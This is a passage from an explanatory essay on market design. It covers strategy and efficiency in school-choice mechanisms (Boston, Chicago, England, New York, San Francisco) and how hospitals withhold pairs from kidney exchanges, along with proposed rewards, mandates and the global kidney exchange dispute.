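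Under the Boston mechanism, student 3's best strategy is to rank B first. No one else ranks B first, so she is certain to get it, which is worth 0.4 to her. Students 1 and 2 each have an even chance of getting A, which is worth 0.8/2 = 0.4. All three do better than under deferred acceptance because student 3, who minds least about missing A, doesn't compete for it.

The economists proved that this holds generally when all students rank the schools in the same order, schools have no priorities, and students with the same values behave alike. Families' tastes do overlap. In Boston in 2007–08, only 8 of the 26 schools that took ninth-graders had more first-choice applicants than seats. If tastes were unrelated, about 22 would have. But Boston's schools also had priorities, which the theorem doesn't cover. Sincere families may benefit too, because strategic families avoid the most popular schools,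 which improves the odds of getting into them. However, an appendix to the paper shows that if schools have strict priorities and all students rank the schools in the same order, a sincere student who learns to strategize never helps anyone else and may hurt them.

Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda wanted districts to recognize that strategy-proofness has a drawback, but they did not want Boston to go back. Pathak and Sönmez (2013), in *School Admissions Reform in Chicago and England*, replied that efficiency comparisons between the two rules depend heavily on the assumptions, because the Boston mechanism's results vary with how well families strategize. A district does not know how well its families strategize or how strongly they feel, so it cannot easily tell whether it is in one of the favorable cases.

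### Bans in England and a second application form in Chicago

Officials in England and Chicago rejected similar rules, apparently without prompting from economists. England's 2007 School Admissions Code banned "first preference first" admissions, in which schools favored children whose parents had ranked them higher. Under the Boston mechanism, every school does this. Alan Johnson, the education secretary, said such a system "forces many parents to play an 'admissions game' with their children's future".

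In the fall of 2009, Chicago changed its rule in the middle of an admissions round. About 14,000 applicants were competing for 3,040 places at nine selective high schools, and each could rank up to four schools. After collecting the lists, officials noticed that high-scoring children were losing places because of the order in which they had ranked schools. They discarded the results before announcing them and let everyone rank again. Under the new rule, the student with the highest score got her first choice, the next student got her favorite among the places left, and so on. Deferred acceptance gives the same result when every school orders applicants by the same score.

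Neither reform made honesty completely safe, because both still limited how many schools applicants could list. A Chicago student who honestly listed the four most competitive schools could be rejected by all of them, even if her score was high enough for the fifth. The district therefore told applicants to rank schools honestly but also to identify schools where they had a reasonable chance. Many English authorities also limited the list. New York adopted deferred acceptance in 2003 but allowed only 12 choices from more than 500 programs, and 20% to 30% of students used all 12.

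Pathak and Sönmez showed that the new rules were still an improvement. They call one rule more manipulable than another if someone can gain by lying under it in every situation where someone can under the other, and in at least one situation where no one can under the other. By this standard, the Boston mechanism with a limit of four choices is more manipulable than deferred acceptance with the same limit, and deferred acceptance becomes less manipulable as the limit rises. Chicago raised its limit to six the following year.

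When Chinese provinces used the Boston mechanism for university admissions, a student with a high exam score who missed her first choice could find her second and third already full. One parent described a child who had to repeat the final year of school for this reason. By 2012, 28 of 31 provinces had adopted a compromise called the *parallel mechanism*, which divides each student's list into bands. A university favors students who placed it in an earlier band, and ranks those who placed it in the same band by exam score alone. The mechanism is equivalent to the Boston mechanism if each band contains one university, and to deferred acceptance if a single band contains the whole list.

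The Boston mechanism remains common in schools. According to figures that Sönmez cites, by 2024 at least some jurisdictions in 50 countries used it for primary education and in 47 for secondary education, compared with 17 and 21 for versions of deferred acceptance. In higher education, deferred acceptance was more common, with 32 countries compared with 11 for the Boston mechanism. Sönmez suggests that people insist more firmly on priorities that students have earned in exams than on those based on an address or a lottery.

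### Trades that deferred acceptance rules out

Respecting priorities can leave students with places they would rather swap. In an example from Sönmez, schools X and Y have one seat each. Alp prefers X but has the highest priority at Y, while Banu prefers Y but has the highest priority at X. Cora also prefers X, where she ranks between Banu and Alp, and she ranks last at Y.

Under deferred acceptance, Cora applies to X and displaces Alp. Alp then displaces Banu at Y, and Banu displaces Cora at X. Cora ends up without a place, while Alp and Banu each have a place at the school the other prefers. Swapping would help them both and leave Cora no worse off, but it would put Alp in X, where Cora has higher priority.

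A district could let students make such swaps afterward, but honesty would no longer be safe. Suppose Alp would go to a private school if he didn't get X. If he honestly lists only X, Cora gets the place instead. She and Banu both have their first choices, so neither wants to swap. If he falsely adds Y to his list, he gets Y and exchanges it with Banu for X, leaving Cora without a place there. Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and Roth (2009), in *Strategy-proofness versus Efficiency in Matching with Indifferences*, proved more generally that no strategy-proof rule can do at least as well as deferred acceptance for every student in every case and better for some student in at least one.

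They estimated the loss to students using the rankings that New York eighth-graders submitted for 2006–07. Some of the loss comes from lotteries, because deferred acceptance treats lottery numbers as if they were real priorities. About 1,500 students, or 1.9%, could have moved to a school they preferred without harming anyone or overriding a real priority. Another 4,300, or 5.5%, could have gained if the city had overridden priorities and schools' own rankings of applicants, but nearly 35,000 students would then have had justified envy. Both estimates assume that families would have submitted the same rankings under a rule that no longer made honesty safe. In Boston, the corresponding losses were negligible.

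New York had a practical reason to respect schools' rankings. Many of its programs choose their own students, and under the old system some schools had concealed places to fill them later with applicants they preferred. A deputy chancellor described how a school with room for 100 new students might declare only 40 seats. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for students but not for schools that rank applicants, so schools had less reason to conceal places but still had some.

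New York officials thought the lottery would be fairer if each student got a new number at every program, so that one bad draw would not hurt a student's chances everywhere. Giving each student a single number did better in the economists' simulations, but officials were not convinced until they saw both methods run on real applications. In the 2006–07 data, the single lottery gave about 2,250 more students their first choice but left nearly 190 more without a place at any school on their list.

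### Misreporting when honesty is best

Families benefit from a strategy-proof rule only if they know they can trust it. Seattle switched from the Boston mechanism to deferred acceptance in 1999 but barely publicized the change. In 2007 Chris MacGregor, a software engineer whose son was starting kindergarten, asked how to rank schools and got conflicting advice. Some people told him never to "throw away" his first choice on a long shot, which would have been sensible under the old rule. He negotiated with the district for three weeks until it let him read the source code, which confirmed that honest ranking was safe. Researchers learned of the 1999 switch only when Seattle went back to the Boston mechanism in 2009.

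Before the Boston reform, Yan Chen and Sönmez tested all three rules in a laboratory. They did not tell participants that deferred acceptance and top trading cycles were strategy-proof. Sönmez regards this as a demanding test, because a real district can tell families that honesty is safe. A substantial number of participants misreported their preferences under both rules, though fewer than under the Boston mechanism. Deferred acceptance still gave the most efficient assignments. Pathak and Sönmez note that about 20% of participants made the opposite mistake of ranking honestly under the Boston mechanism, where honesty was a poor strategy.

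People also misreport when their careers are at stake. Avinatan Hassidim, Assaf Romm and Ran Shorrer studied Israel's match for graduate programs in psychology, which uses a form of deferred acceptance. Applicants could list the same program with and without a scholarship, and some ranked the unfunded place above the funded one. *Pick-an-Object Mechanisms* (Bó and Hakimov, 2022) cites this as one of several studies of real matches in which participants chose strategies that could not do better than honesty and might do worse. Many such mistakes are harmless. For example, an applicant who omits a program that would have rejected her anyway ends up with the same place. But because people make these mistakes even under a strategy-proof rule, officials cannot treat every list as a true record of what people want.

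### Making honesty obvious

The economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard in 2017. A rule is *obviously strategy-proof* if, at any point where a participant might first depart from honesty, the worst outcome she could get by staying honest is at least as good as the best she could get by departing.

The sealed second-price auction fails this test. If Ana values an object at 100 and bids 100, she may lose and gain nothing. If she bids 90, she may win at a price near zero and gain almost 100. To see why 100 is still the better bid, she has to compare the two bids against each possible rival bid. In an ascending *clock auction*, the price rises in steps and bidders say at each step whether they are staying in. At a price of 70, Ana gains nothing if she leaves, and at worst gains nothing if she stays and plans to leave at 100, so she doesn't have to think about her rivals. In laboratory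 experiments, bidders are honest more often in clock auctions than in sealed ones.

Deferred acceptance is not obviously strategy-proof, for the same reason as the sealed auction. A family with low priority at A and B may honestly rank A first and end up with C, while a family that ranks B first may get B. Li showed that no obviously strategy-proof procedure can reproduce top trading cycles for every set of priorities, and Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski later showed the same for any rule that prevents justified envy. A district that orders all students by a single exam score can avoid the problem by calling them in order of score and letting each choose from the places left.

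Inácio Bó and Rustamdjan Hakimov compared procedures in the laboratory and found that participants behaved most honestly under the obviously strategy-proof versions. But in one version of top trading cycles, 93% of participants followed the honest strategy when it meant taking the best item on offer, and only 56% did when it meant passing and waiting for something better. A procedure can therefore meet the standard and still confuse many people. Other researchers have questioned whether obviousness, in Li's sense, is what makes people more honest in these experiments.

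Bó and Hakimov suggest running rules such as deferred acceptance by asking students for one choice at a time. A student picks her favorite school from a menu. If someone with higher priority displaces her, she picks again from the schools still open to her. In theory this gives a weaker guarantee than submitting a full ranking, because honesty is a best reply to honest behavior by others but not to everything they might do. In experiments, people were still honest more often. The procedure takes longer than a single computation. France, which has admitted students to college through successive offers since 2018, gives them between one and five days to answer each offer.

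## Kidney exchange from 2004: hospitals hold patients back

Almost every country forbids the sale of kidneys, so hospitals, like school districts, have to allocate something scarce without prices. In 2024, 49,249 adults joined the American waiting list and surgeons performed 27,660 kidney transplants (Lentine, Smith and colleagues, *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*). A healthy person can live with one kidney, and many patients have a relative or friend who is willing to donate, but often the patient's immune system would reject that person's kidney. Kidney exchange lets these patients trade donors. Computers can find the best trades in very large pools, but only among the patient-donor pairs that hospitals submit, and hospitals have reasons to hold some back.

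### Cycles and chains

Blood type rules out many donors. A type O patient can take a kidney only from a type O donor. Type A and type B patients can take their own type or O, and type AB patients can take any. A patient may also have antibodies against a donor's tissue. Doctors call patients with antibodies against many donors *sensitized*.

In the simplest exchange, a type A patient whose wife is type B trades donors with a type B patient whose brother is type A. The surgeon Felix Rapaport proposed such trades in 1986, and South Korean doctors carried out the first in 1991, according to *Influencing Policy and Transforming Institutions* (Sönmez and Ünver, 2023). New England started the first American program in 2001, but its 14 transplant centers had no shared database and completed only four trades in almost three years. More often they used *list exchange*, in which the donor gives a kidney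 to a stranger on the waiting list and the donor's own patient moves up that list. This troubled doctors because the patients who moved up were likely to be type O, while their donors usually were not. Type O patients without a donor then had to wait longer for one of the few kidneys they could use.

In the fall of 2003 Alvin Roth, Tayfun Sönmez and Utku Ünver took a new design for kidney exchange to Francis Delmonico, the medical director of the New England Organ Bank. Delmonico asked them to drop list exchange, allow only two-way trades, and assume that patients had no preference among compatible donors, so that nobody would compete for particular donors. The economists agreed, and the region approved the program in September 2004.

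The original design allowed compatible pairs to take part, since a patient might trade a compatible donor for a better one. Because of the assumption about preferences, the revised design admitted only incompatible pairs, and many later programs copied it. Sönmez and Ünver cite an estimate that including pairs with compatible blood types could raise the number of American exchange transplants by as much as 160%.

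The economists soon persuaded the doctors to allow three-way trades. In a *cycle*, each pair's donor gives to the next pair's patient, and the last donor gives to the first patient. Hospitals perform all the operations at the same time, because otherwise a donor could back out once her own patient had a kidney, and another pair would have given a kidney without receiving one. A three-way cycle takes six operations, and programs usually don't allow longer cycles.

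A *chain* starts with an altruistic donor, who gives a kidney to a stranger. The stranger's own donor then gives to the next patient, and so on. Every pair receives a kidney before giving one, so if a donor backs out, the next pair is disappointed but still has a kidney to trade. The operations can therefore take place weeks or months apart. Roth (2026) recalls in *The first non-simultaneous kidney exchange chain, and the APKD's 20th anniversary* that the Alliance for Paired Kidney Donation ran the first chain of this kind, starting in 2007 with a donor named Matt Jones. An early chain reached ten transplants in eight months. Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues (2019) report in *Market Failure in Kidney Exchange* that chains came to produce about 90% of the transplants at the National Kidney Registry, the largest American exchange, although most chains had only four or five transplants.

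### The clearing problem

Choosing trades one at a time can reduce the number of transplants. Suppose pair 2 can trade with pair 1 or pair 3, and pair 3 can also trade with pair 4. A coordinator who starts by matching pairs 2 and 3 leaves pairs 1 and 4 with no one to trade with. Matching 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 gives all four patients a kidney.

The *clearing problem* is to find the best combination of cycles and chains in the whole pool. For each permitted cycle or chain *c*, let *w*(*c*) be its weight, which in the simplest case is the number of transplants it contains. Let *x*(*c*) be 1 if the operator chooses it and 0 if not. The operator has to

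maximize Σ *w*(*c*) *x*(*c*) over all *c*,

subject to Σ *x*(*c*) ≤ 1 over the *c* that include *i*, for every pair or altruistic donor *i*.

The constraint keeps anyone from taking part in two exchanges at once. The National Kidney Registry uses its weights mostly to break ties, keeping in the pool the patients and donors who will be easier to match later. Weights can also reflect moral judgments about which patients should come first.

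Limiting cycles to three pairs makes it hard to find the best set of cycles. No known method is fast for every pool, and the number of possible three-way cycles grows with the cube of the number of pairs. If each donor is compatible with a fifth of the patients, a pool of 1,000 pairs contains about 2.7 million such cycles, and a pool of 10,000 contains about 2.7 billion. A computer could find the best set quickly, even in a large pool, if the exchange allowed only two-way trades or allowed cycles of any length.

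In 2007 Abraham, Blum and Sandholm got around this by leaving most of the cycles out. Their solver starts with a small set of cycles and finds the best solution using only those, temporarily allowing fractional values of *x*. From that solution it calculates how much each pair is worth to the total. A missing cycle can improve the solution only if its weight exceeds the combined worth of its pairs. The solver searches for such cycles, adds them and solves again. When it finds no more, it can safely ignore the rest. If some values of *x* are still fractions, it repeats the process with particular exchanges forced in or out. The method solved simulated pools of 10,000 pairs, whereas the National Kidney Registry registered 1,265 pairs between April 2012 and December 2014.

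Agarwal and colleagues simulated the Registry's choices by first solving the problem with no limit on cycle length. Whenever the solution contained a cycle that was too long, they added a constraint forbidding that cycle and solved again.

### What the exchanges achieved

American hospitals performed about 400 exchange transplants in 2008 and about 800 in 2017. In 2024, exchanges accounted for 23.4% of the 6,419 transplants from living donors, or about 1,500. The National Kidney Registry alone reports 1,744 for that year, but its count of "facilitated" transplants is broader. It includes some donations made directly to a chosen patient, as well as vouchers, which let a donor give now so that someone else can receive a kidney later (National Kidney Registry, 2024).

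Sensitized patients have benefited most. In 2021, exchanges supplied a fifth of all living-donor transplants for American adults but half of those for sensitized patients, according to *Kidney Paired Donation (KPD) in Brazil*. Exchange also saves money despite the cost of coordinating hospitals and shipping kidneys. *Economic Evaluations of Kidney Paired Donation, ABO-Incompatible Kidney Transplantation, and Maintenance Dialysis* cites a Mayo Clinic study that put the saving compared with long-term dialysis at about $100,000 per transplant.

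South Korea, where kidney exchange began, largely stopped using it as doctors got better at suppressing patients' antibodies. Roth (2026), in *Kidney exchange may (re)emerge in Korea*, reports that one center arranged six two-way trades between 2022 and 2025, five of them for patients whose antibody treatment had failed or seemed likely to fail.

Many of the matches a computer proposes don't lead to a transplant. Doctors or patients may refuse a donor, or a final blood test may reveal an incompatibility. In Britain, 71% of the transplants identified between April 2021 and March 2025 went ahead, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Annual Report on Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2025). Agarwal and colleagues had no direct record of how often proposed matches failed in America, so they estimated the rate by adjusting a simulation until it resembled the Registry's results. In the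 best fit, a fifth of proposals failed at medical review and another fifth at blood testing.

At those rates, a proposed transplant has a 64% chance of surviving both stages. If failures are independent, a two-way cycle survives 41% of the time, a three-way cycle 26%, and a ten-way cycle about 1%. This is another reason to keep cycles short. When a transplant in a chain fails, the ones before it can still go ahead.

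Exchange also helps some patients much less than others. In the same four years, 72% of British type A patients with type O donors received a transplant through the scheme, compared with 31% of type O patients with type A donors. Only 3 of the 96 most sensitized patients received one.

### Why a hospital withholds pairs

Hospitals largely decide which pairs enter an exchange. The planners of the first multi-hospital exchanges assumed that a hospital would submit all its pairs or none. Many hospitals instead submitted some and matched others themselves.

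Suppose hospital A has two patient-donor pairs, *a*1 and *a*2, who can trade with each other. Pair *a*1 could instead join a three-way cycle with pairs *b* and *c* from other hospitals, and no other trades are possible. An exchange that maximizes transplants would use the three-way cycle, but only one of the three kidneys would go to a patient at A. If A withholds both pairs and performs the trade itself, two of its patients get kidneys and the patients in *b* and *c* get none. The total falls from three transplants to two, even though A's doctors did the best they could for their own patients.

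The exchange could make participation individually rational by promising each hospital at least as many transplants as it could perform alone. In this small pool, however, that promise would force the exchange to choose A's internal trade, so the transplant would still be lost.

Keeping the promise can lose even more transplants. Suppose A has three pairs that can form a cycle, and two of them could instead each join a separate cycle with two outside pairs. These two cycles would produce six transplants, two of them for A's patients. To give A the three it could perform alone, the exchange has to use A's own cycle instead, which produces only three in total.

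Itai Ashlagi and Alvin Roth showed in *Free Riding and Participation in Large Scale, Multi-Hospital Kidney Exchange* (2014) that making the promise greatly reduces the number of transplants in the worst case, but only slightly in almost every large pool. In the first example, a larger pool would probably contain another match for *a*2, so the exchange could use *a*1 in the three-way cycle and still give A two transplants. Without the promise, many transplants could be lost because hospitals would keep their easily matched pairs.

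Even with this promise, a hospital can gain by withholding pairs. Suppose an exchange allows only two-way trades and hospital A has three pairs. Pairs *a*1 and *a*2 can trade with each other, *a*1 can also trade with *b*, and *c* can trade with either *a*2 or *a*3. The exchange might match *a*1 with *b* and *a*3 with *c*. That gives A two transplants, as many as it could perform alone. But if A matches *a*1 with *a*2 internally and submits only *a*3, it gets three, and *b* is left out. The exchange is therefore individually rational for hospitals but not strategy-proof. Ashlagi and Roth proposed a mechanism to address this problem too. Agarwal and colleagues, who include Ashlagi, caution that it could still be inefficient in practice, because it is based on a model in which all the pairs are present at once, while real pairs arrive over time.

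### Counting the lost transplants

Agarwal and colleagues combined federal records of every American kidney transplant from 2008 to 2014 with records from the three largest exchanges. The records were anonymous, so they linked them by details such as blood type, tissue type, date and hospital. They found that 62% of exchange transplants took place within a single hospital and outside the three exchanges. Only 41% of the hospitals that performed exchange transplants used the National Kidney Registry, and those hospitals arranged 59% of their exchange transplants through it.

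The use of type O donors shows that some of these internal trades were wasteful. When a type O kidney goes to a patient who could have used another type, a type O patient may go without. The Registry gave 6.5% of its type O kidneys to patients of other types, and about half of those patients were highly sensitized and might have had no other option. Hospitals' internal trades gave 22.8% of their type O kidneys to patients of other types, almost none of whom were highly sensitized. The economists calculated that if hospitals had used type O donors as efficiently as the Registry did, about 250 more patients could have received transplants over the seven years.

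To estimate the total loss, they simulated the Registry day by day with different numbers of pairs arriving. At its actual size, the Registry produced 0.51 transplants per donor. A program the size of the median hospital's, with nine donors a year, would produce only 0.16, and even the largest hospital program, with 109 donors a year, would produce 0.42. Doubling the Registry's size would raise its rate only to 0.55. Most of the benefit therefore comes from moving pairs out of very small pools, and two or three national exchanges could achieve nearly all of it.

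If these figures held for every hospital, about 500 transplants a year were lost, equal to 63% of the roughly 800 that took place. This estimate assumes that hospitals have the same mix of patients and donors as the Registry, match them equally well, and match them in isolation. A more cautious estimate of about 240 a year, or 30%, counts only hospitals outside the Registry and the quarter of its members that used it least. It also assumes that hospitals in one of the two smaller exchanges matched as efficiently as those exchanges did. Both estimates depend on the simulation's settings, including its calibrated failure rates, but the lower one held up when the economists changed them.

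### Poor rewards and private costs

When a hospital submits a pair to an exchange, its reward is the chance that its patient will get a kidney. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the reward should instead be close to the pair's *marginal product*, the number of extra transplants the pair makes possible in the whole exchange. If *f*(*q*) is the number of transplants produced from a yearly flow *q* of different types of submission, the marginal product of type *i* is ∂*f*/∂*q*(*i*). In a small exchange, where growth raises efficiency, rewards equal to marginal product would add up to more transplants than the exchange produces, so the exchange would have to reduce the rewards. At the Registry's size, the necessary reduction is close to zero.

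A type A patient may be unable to use her type O donor's kidney because of her antibodies. If she has few antibodies against other donors, the Registry has about an 80% chance of matching her. But the pair adds 1.34 transplants on average, because the type O kidney can go to a patient who is hard to match. A hospital with two such pairs can swap the kidneys internally and get two transplants for its own patients, or submit the pairs and get an expected 1.6. Submitting them would produce about 2.7 transplants across the exchange. Because the hospital's own patients do better if it keeps the pairs, it does so, and about 0.7 of a transplant is lost overall.

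Other pairs are rewarded more than they contribute. A type O patient with a type A donor and few antibodies has about a 36% chance of a match but adds only 0.05 transplants, because she usually takes a kidney that another type O patient would have received. The Registry's software maximized its objective over the pairs it had, but that objective ignored how matches affect which pairs hospitals submit later.

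Hospitals also pay most of the costs of taking part, including tests, staff time and fees. The Registry charged about $10,000 a year plus $4,000 per transplant. Most of the benefit goes to patients, who live longer, and to insurers, who save on dialysis. Suppose submitting a pair costs $10,000 and the hospital values a transplant at $50,000. The cost is then a fifth of a transplant's value to the hospital, but less than a hundredth of its value to society, which is $1.1 million by one estimate. Economists call this an *agency problem*, because the hospital decides on behalf of people whose gains it only partly shares.

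Small hospitals participated least, although they had the fewest chances to match patients internally, and agency problems help to explain why. About 30% of hospitals performing 50 kidney transplants a year used the Registry, compared with 80% of those performing 250. Among large hospitals, UC Davis arranged almost none of its exchange transplants through the Registry, while UCLA arranged more than three-quarters, so policy or habit at individual hospitals probably matters too.

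Agarwal and colleagues could not measure how strongly hospitals would respond to better rewards, but under a wide range of assumptions, better rewards alone would add 55 to 120 transplants a year. Even the cautious estimate of the loss is 240, so they concluded that costs matter too and that exchanges need both better rewards and subsidies.

### Points, payments and mandates

Agarwal and colleagues proposed giving each hospital an account of points. A hospital would lose one point whenever one of its patients received a transplant, and earn points when an exchange used a pair it had submitted. The award for each pair would equal its marginal product divided by its chance of a match. The type A patient with a type O donor would earn her hospital about 1.7 points, for a net gain of 0.7. The type O patient with a type A donor would earn 0.14, for a net loss of 0.86. Hospitals would earn points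 on transplant instead of on submission, so that they couldn't collect points for pairs that never intended to take part.

Exchanges have tried simpler rewards. A hospital that submits an altruistic donor usually gets a kidney for one of its patients who has no donor. After 2014 the National Kidney Registry began testing a broader system to attract easily matched pairs. Hospitals accepted the idea, but as far as Agarwal and colleagues knew, the rewards did not follow marginal products. Growth since then is weak evidence that such rewards work, because the National Kidney Registry (2024) attributes its growth to other causes, including more referrals of potential donors and more compatible pairs looking for a better match.

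Including those compatible pairs partly reverses the restriction of 2004. They bring in type O donors, and the Registry credits them with cutting the median wait for type O patients from 3.4 months to 2.5. Sönmez and Ünver cite an estimate that every 10% of compatible pairs who joined would add about 180 transplants a year. They also propose giving the patients in these pairs priority for a deceased donor's kidney if the first transplant later fails. Patients might not need that priority for 15 or 20 years, so they would have to trust that the promise would still be kept. In 2023, the national transplant network was considering a points system that might weaken the priority it had promised to past living donors. The president of the American Society of Nephrology called such a change "a massive violation of trust".

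In July 2025 Medicare began a trial, the Increasing Organ Transplant Access Model, which pays or penalizes 103 hospitals partly according to how many kidney transplants they perform. This makes each transplant more valuable to the hospital, but the trial also covers kidneys from deceased donors and does not specifically target the costs of exchange. Its results alone therefore cannot show what the subsidies that Agarwal and colleagues proposed would achieve.

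Britain, Canada and the Netherlands require hospitals to use a single national exchange. In Britain, 164 of the 874 adult living-donor transplants in 2024–25 were paired donations, or 19%, a smaller share than in the United States. The British scheme also accepts compatible pairs, which made up 15% of the pairs registered between 2019 and 2025. The comparison with the United States shows that a mandate alone doesn't guarantee that exchange will account for a larger share of transplants. The two countries differ in many other ways, including their supply of altruistic donors, so this isn't evidence that mandates fail.

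A mandate can even reduce transplants if hospitals can respond by arranging fewer exchanges. Agarwal and colleagues imagine a hospital that can match 30% of its pairs internally, while a national exchange would match half. The hospital values each transplant at $50,000. Without a mandate, it submits its pairs if doing so costs less than $10,000 per pair, and otherwise matches them itself. If the government bans internal trades, it submits them as long as the cost is no more than $25,000 per pair. Above that, it stops arranging exchanges, and the 30% lose their transplants. A subsidy that brought the cost down would remove this danger.

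### The dispute over global kidney exchange

Michael Rees, a surgeon in the alliance that ran the first non-simultaneous chain, and Alvin Roth promoted another way to find easily matched pairs. In poorer countries, some patients have a compatible donor but can't pay for surgery. *Global kidney exchange* pays for such a patient's transplant if the donor's kidney can start a trade in a rich country. For example, suppose a patient from a poor country has type A blood and a type O donor. The pair could trade with a type O American whose donor is type A.

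Supporters argue that both patients get a kidney and that the foreign patient would otherwise get none. The money is available because a transplant saves Medicare about $270,000 compared with dialysis. The philosophers Francesca Minerva, Julian Savulescu and Peter Singer defended the program in *The Lancet* in 2019 against the charge that it exploits the poor.

The Declaration of Istanbul Custodian Group, which campaigns against organ trafficking, made that charge. It also called the program deceptive, said that helping poor patients in return for "donated" organs was trafficking, and warned that more donors would be secretly paid for their kidneys. The group's executive director, Francis Delmonico, had helped launch the New England program. Transplant bodies of the Council of Europe and the European Union also opposed global exchange.

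Much of the disagreement is about what the money pays for. Supporters see it as removing a financial obstacle, much as ordinary exchange removes a biological one, while critics see it as a price for the donor's kidney. The program selects foreign pairs partly for their usefulness to American patients, which supports the critics' description, but ordinary exchange also helps only patients whose donor can donate to someone else. The warning about secret payments is harder to answer by comparison with ordinary exchange, because it depends on whether hospitals can check a donor's motives in another country, and the benefit to both patients doesn't settle that.

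Between January 2015 and February 2022, global exchange produced 52 transplants, 17 for foreign patients and 35 for Americans. Ordinary American exchanges produced more than 6,000 in the same period. Sönmez and Ünver, who favor a different way of attracting compatible pairs, take no position on the ethical charges but blame the opposition for the small numbers. The patients who took part may well have been better off for it, but many of the doctors and officials whose cooperation the program needed did not consider it legitimate. In 2004 the economists had dropped list exchange because Delmonico considered it unfair to type O patients, but Rees and Roth went ahead with global exchange despite his objections.

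## School assignment from 2011: computed plans the public rejected

School systems that use computed plans need the cooperation of far more people than kidney exchanges do, and several have lost it. Some critics objected to the results. Others complained that nobody could explain them, or that the people who chose the rule had no right to. Officials can answer the first complaint by changing the rule and the second by publishing it, but neither step settles who should choose the rule.

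### San Francisco's "lottery"

San Francisco has spent more than 40 years trying to stop segregated neighborhoods from producing segregated schools. The district bused children between neighborhoods in the 1970s, but parents hated it and many left, according to the public broadcaster KQED. It then combined parental choice with racial quotas until a legal challenge forced it to drop the quotas. In 2011 it introduced a system that let families rank as many of the city's elementary programs as they liked. Robertson, Nguyen and Salehi (2021) report in *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* that the district wanted to reverse racial isolation and the concentration of underserved students in the same schools. It also promised fair access to opportunities and transparency at every stage.

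When a program had too many applicants, the district gave priority first to children with a sibling there, then to children from the fifth of census tracts with the lowest test scores, and then to children from the school's attendance area. It hoped the test-score priority would integrate schools. A separate lottery at each program broke the remaining ties. The district placed children who got none of their listed choices at the nearest school with room.

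The original algorithm took the schools in random order and offered each school's seats, in priority order, to children who had listed it at any rank. A child with several offers kept the one she had ranked highest, and the freed seats went to children with no offers. The algorithm then swapped pairs of children who would both gain by trading places. The district told KQED that this last step affected 10% of first-round kindergarten offers in 2017–18.

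Economists had recommended swapping to prevent gaming, but it gave families a reason to list popular schools they did not want, because they might be able to trade a seat at one for a seat they preferred. Each extra school on the list gave them another chance at a seat to trade. For example, a family with an independent 10% chance at each of ten popular schools would have a 65% chance of getting at least one. One couple told KQED that they had listed 17 schools, only a handful of which they wanted, and had not gotten a seat at any of them.

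Allman, Ashlagi and colleagues, who later worked with the district, found in *Designing School Choice for Diversity in the San Francisco Unified School District* that the algorithm was neither strategy-proof nor free of justified envy. Parents who suspected that others could game the system were therefore right, although Robertson and colleagues describe the algorithm as strategy-proof and treat parents' scheming as contrary to its incentives. On the team's advice, the district switched in 2019 to deferred acceptance, which makes honest ranking safe. The school board had already voted in December 2018 to replace the whole system, because segregation had increased since 2011 and parents were widely dissatisfied.

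### What the designers assumed about families

Robertson and colleagues interviewed 13 parents in 2020 to find out why the system had disappointed people. They also analyzed 12 Reddit threads and the 2017 kindergarten applications of 4,594 children. They concluded that the design relied on several false assumptions.

One assumption was that families already know which schools they prefer. San Francisco has 72 elementary schools, and one parent compared touring them to a full-time job. Many parents relied on other parents' opinions instead, so their rankings partly reflected schools' reputations. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, report that white, well-off parents acknowledged that their peers strongly preferred a few schools seen as the "best", which often had more white and well-off students.

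The design also assumed that families were equally informed and equally able to take part. Families with the priority for low-scoring tracts ranked 5.5 schools on average, while other families ranked 11.6. Families with the priority may have ranked fewer schools only because they were confident of getting a place, since 96% of them got their first choice, compared with 58% of the others. But Allman and colleagues found that differences in list length by race and income remained after they took the priority into account. In 2018–19, white applicants listed an average of 15.9 programs and Black applicants 3.4.

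A right to apply anywhere is less useful to a family that cannot travel. One parent without a car recalled a district counselor suggesting a school three blocks uphill for a kindergartner with special needs. Children with the priority enrolled in schools where, on average, 45% of third-graders met the state's English standard, compared with 32% at their neighborhood schools and 57% at the schools other children attended. As in Boston before 2005, the share of families who got their first choice made the system look better than it was.

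Finally, the designers expected families to accept a result once someone had explained the procedure. But none of the 13 parents felt they clearly understood it. The lottery only broke ties, but many parents thought the whole process was random, and one said, "It could be bingo in the background for all I know."

The interviews cannot show how common these problems were. The researchers recruited parents through four online parenting groups and interviewed them in English. The 12 who described their backgrounds all lived in households with at least one college graduate, and nine lived in households with a graduate degree. Only one reported a low income, and none was Black. The interviews show that educated parents with time to spare found the system confusing, but they provide little information about the families the district most wanted to help. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot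 fully explain why those families ranked the schools they did. The application records cover a much wider range of families but contain only their lists, not their reasons. Because the interviews took place after the switch to deferred acceptance, some parents may have been describing the new algorithm.

### How much segregation did the algorithm cause?

In 2018 many San Francisco schools were more segregated than the neighborhoods around them. This suggests that citywide choice increased segregation at some schools, but it does not show how segregated they would have been otherwise. When Allman and colleagues simulated automatic assignment to neighborhood schools, diversity did not improve. If segregation would have been about as bad without citywide choice, the algorithm was probably not the main cause. Housing alone can produce a similar pattern, especially in elementary schools, which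 draw on small areas, as *Merging public elementary schools to reduce racial/ethnic segregation* points out.

Families' rankings were segregated too. Robertson and Salehi cite a district finding that schools would have remained heavily segregated even if every child had received her first choice. Allman and colleagues also simulated a city divided into nine zones, each drawn to contain a diverse population. With free choice inside the zones, 24% of Black, Latino and Pacific Islander children would have attended high-poverty schools, those whose share of low-income students was more than 15% above the district average. Reserving seats at each school for children from different types of neighborhood reduced this to 11%.

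These rankings reflected more than taste. The district guaranteed buses only to the roughly 3% of students who qualified through special education, so some families may have ranked a nearby school because they could not reach a better one. A council of Black parents also told the district that their children faced racism in racially diverse classrooms. The records don't show whether a family ranked a local school for these reasons or simply preferred it.

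Private and charter schools also affect who attends public schools. Nearly 20% of families in the assignment process eventually left for a private or charter school. About a third of those who left had received their first choice, so disappointing assignments cannot explain all the departures. The simulations did not estimate how many more families would leave under a different rule.

None of this excuses the district's design. The algorithm was designed to satisfy families' rankings, but the district's first goal was integration, and its admission priorities were too weak to achieve it. In the simulations, citywide choice with stronger priorities reduced segregation about as much as zones with reserved seats.

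| | Actual assignment, 2018–19 | Citywide choice, stronger priorities | Nine zones, reserved seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children placed in one of their top three programs | 80% | 74% | 59% |
| Average distance to school | 1.39 miles | 1.91 miles | 1.29 miles |
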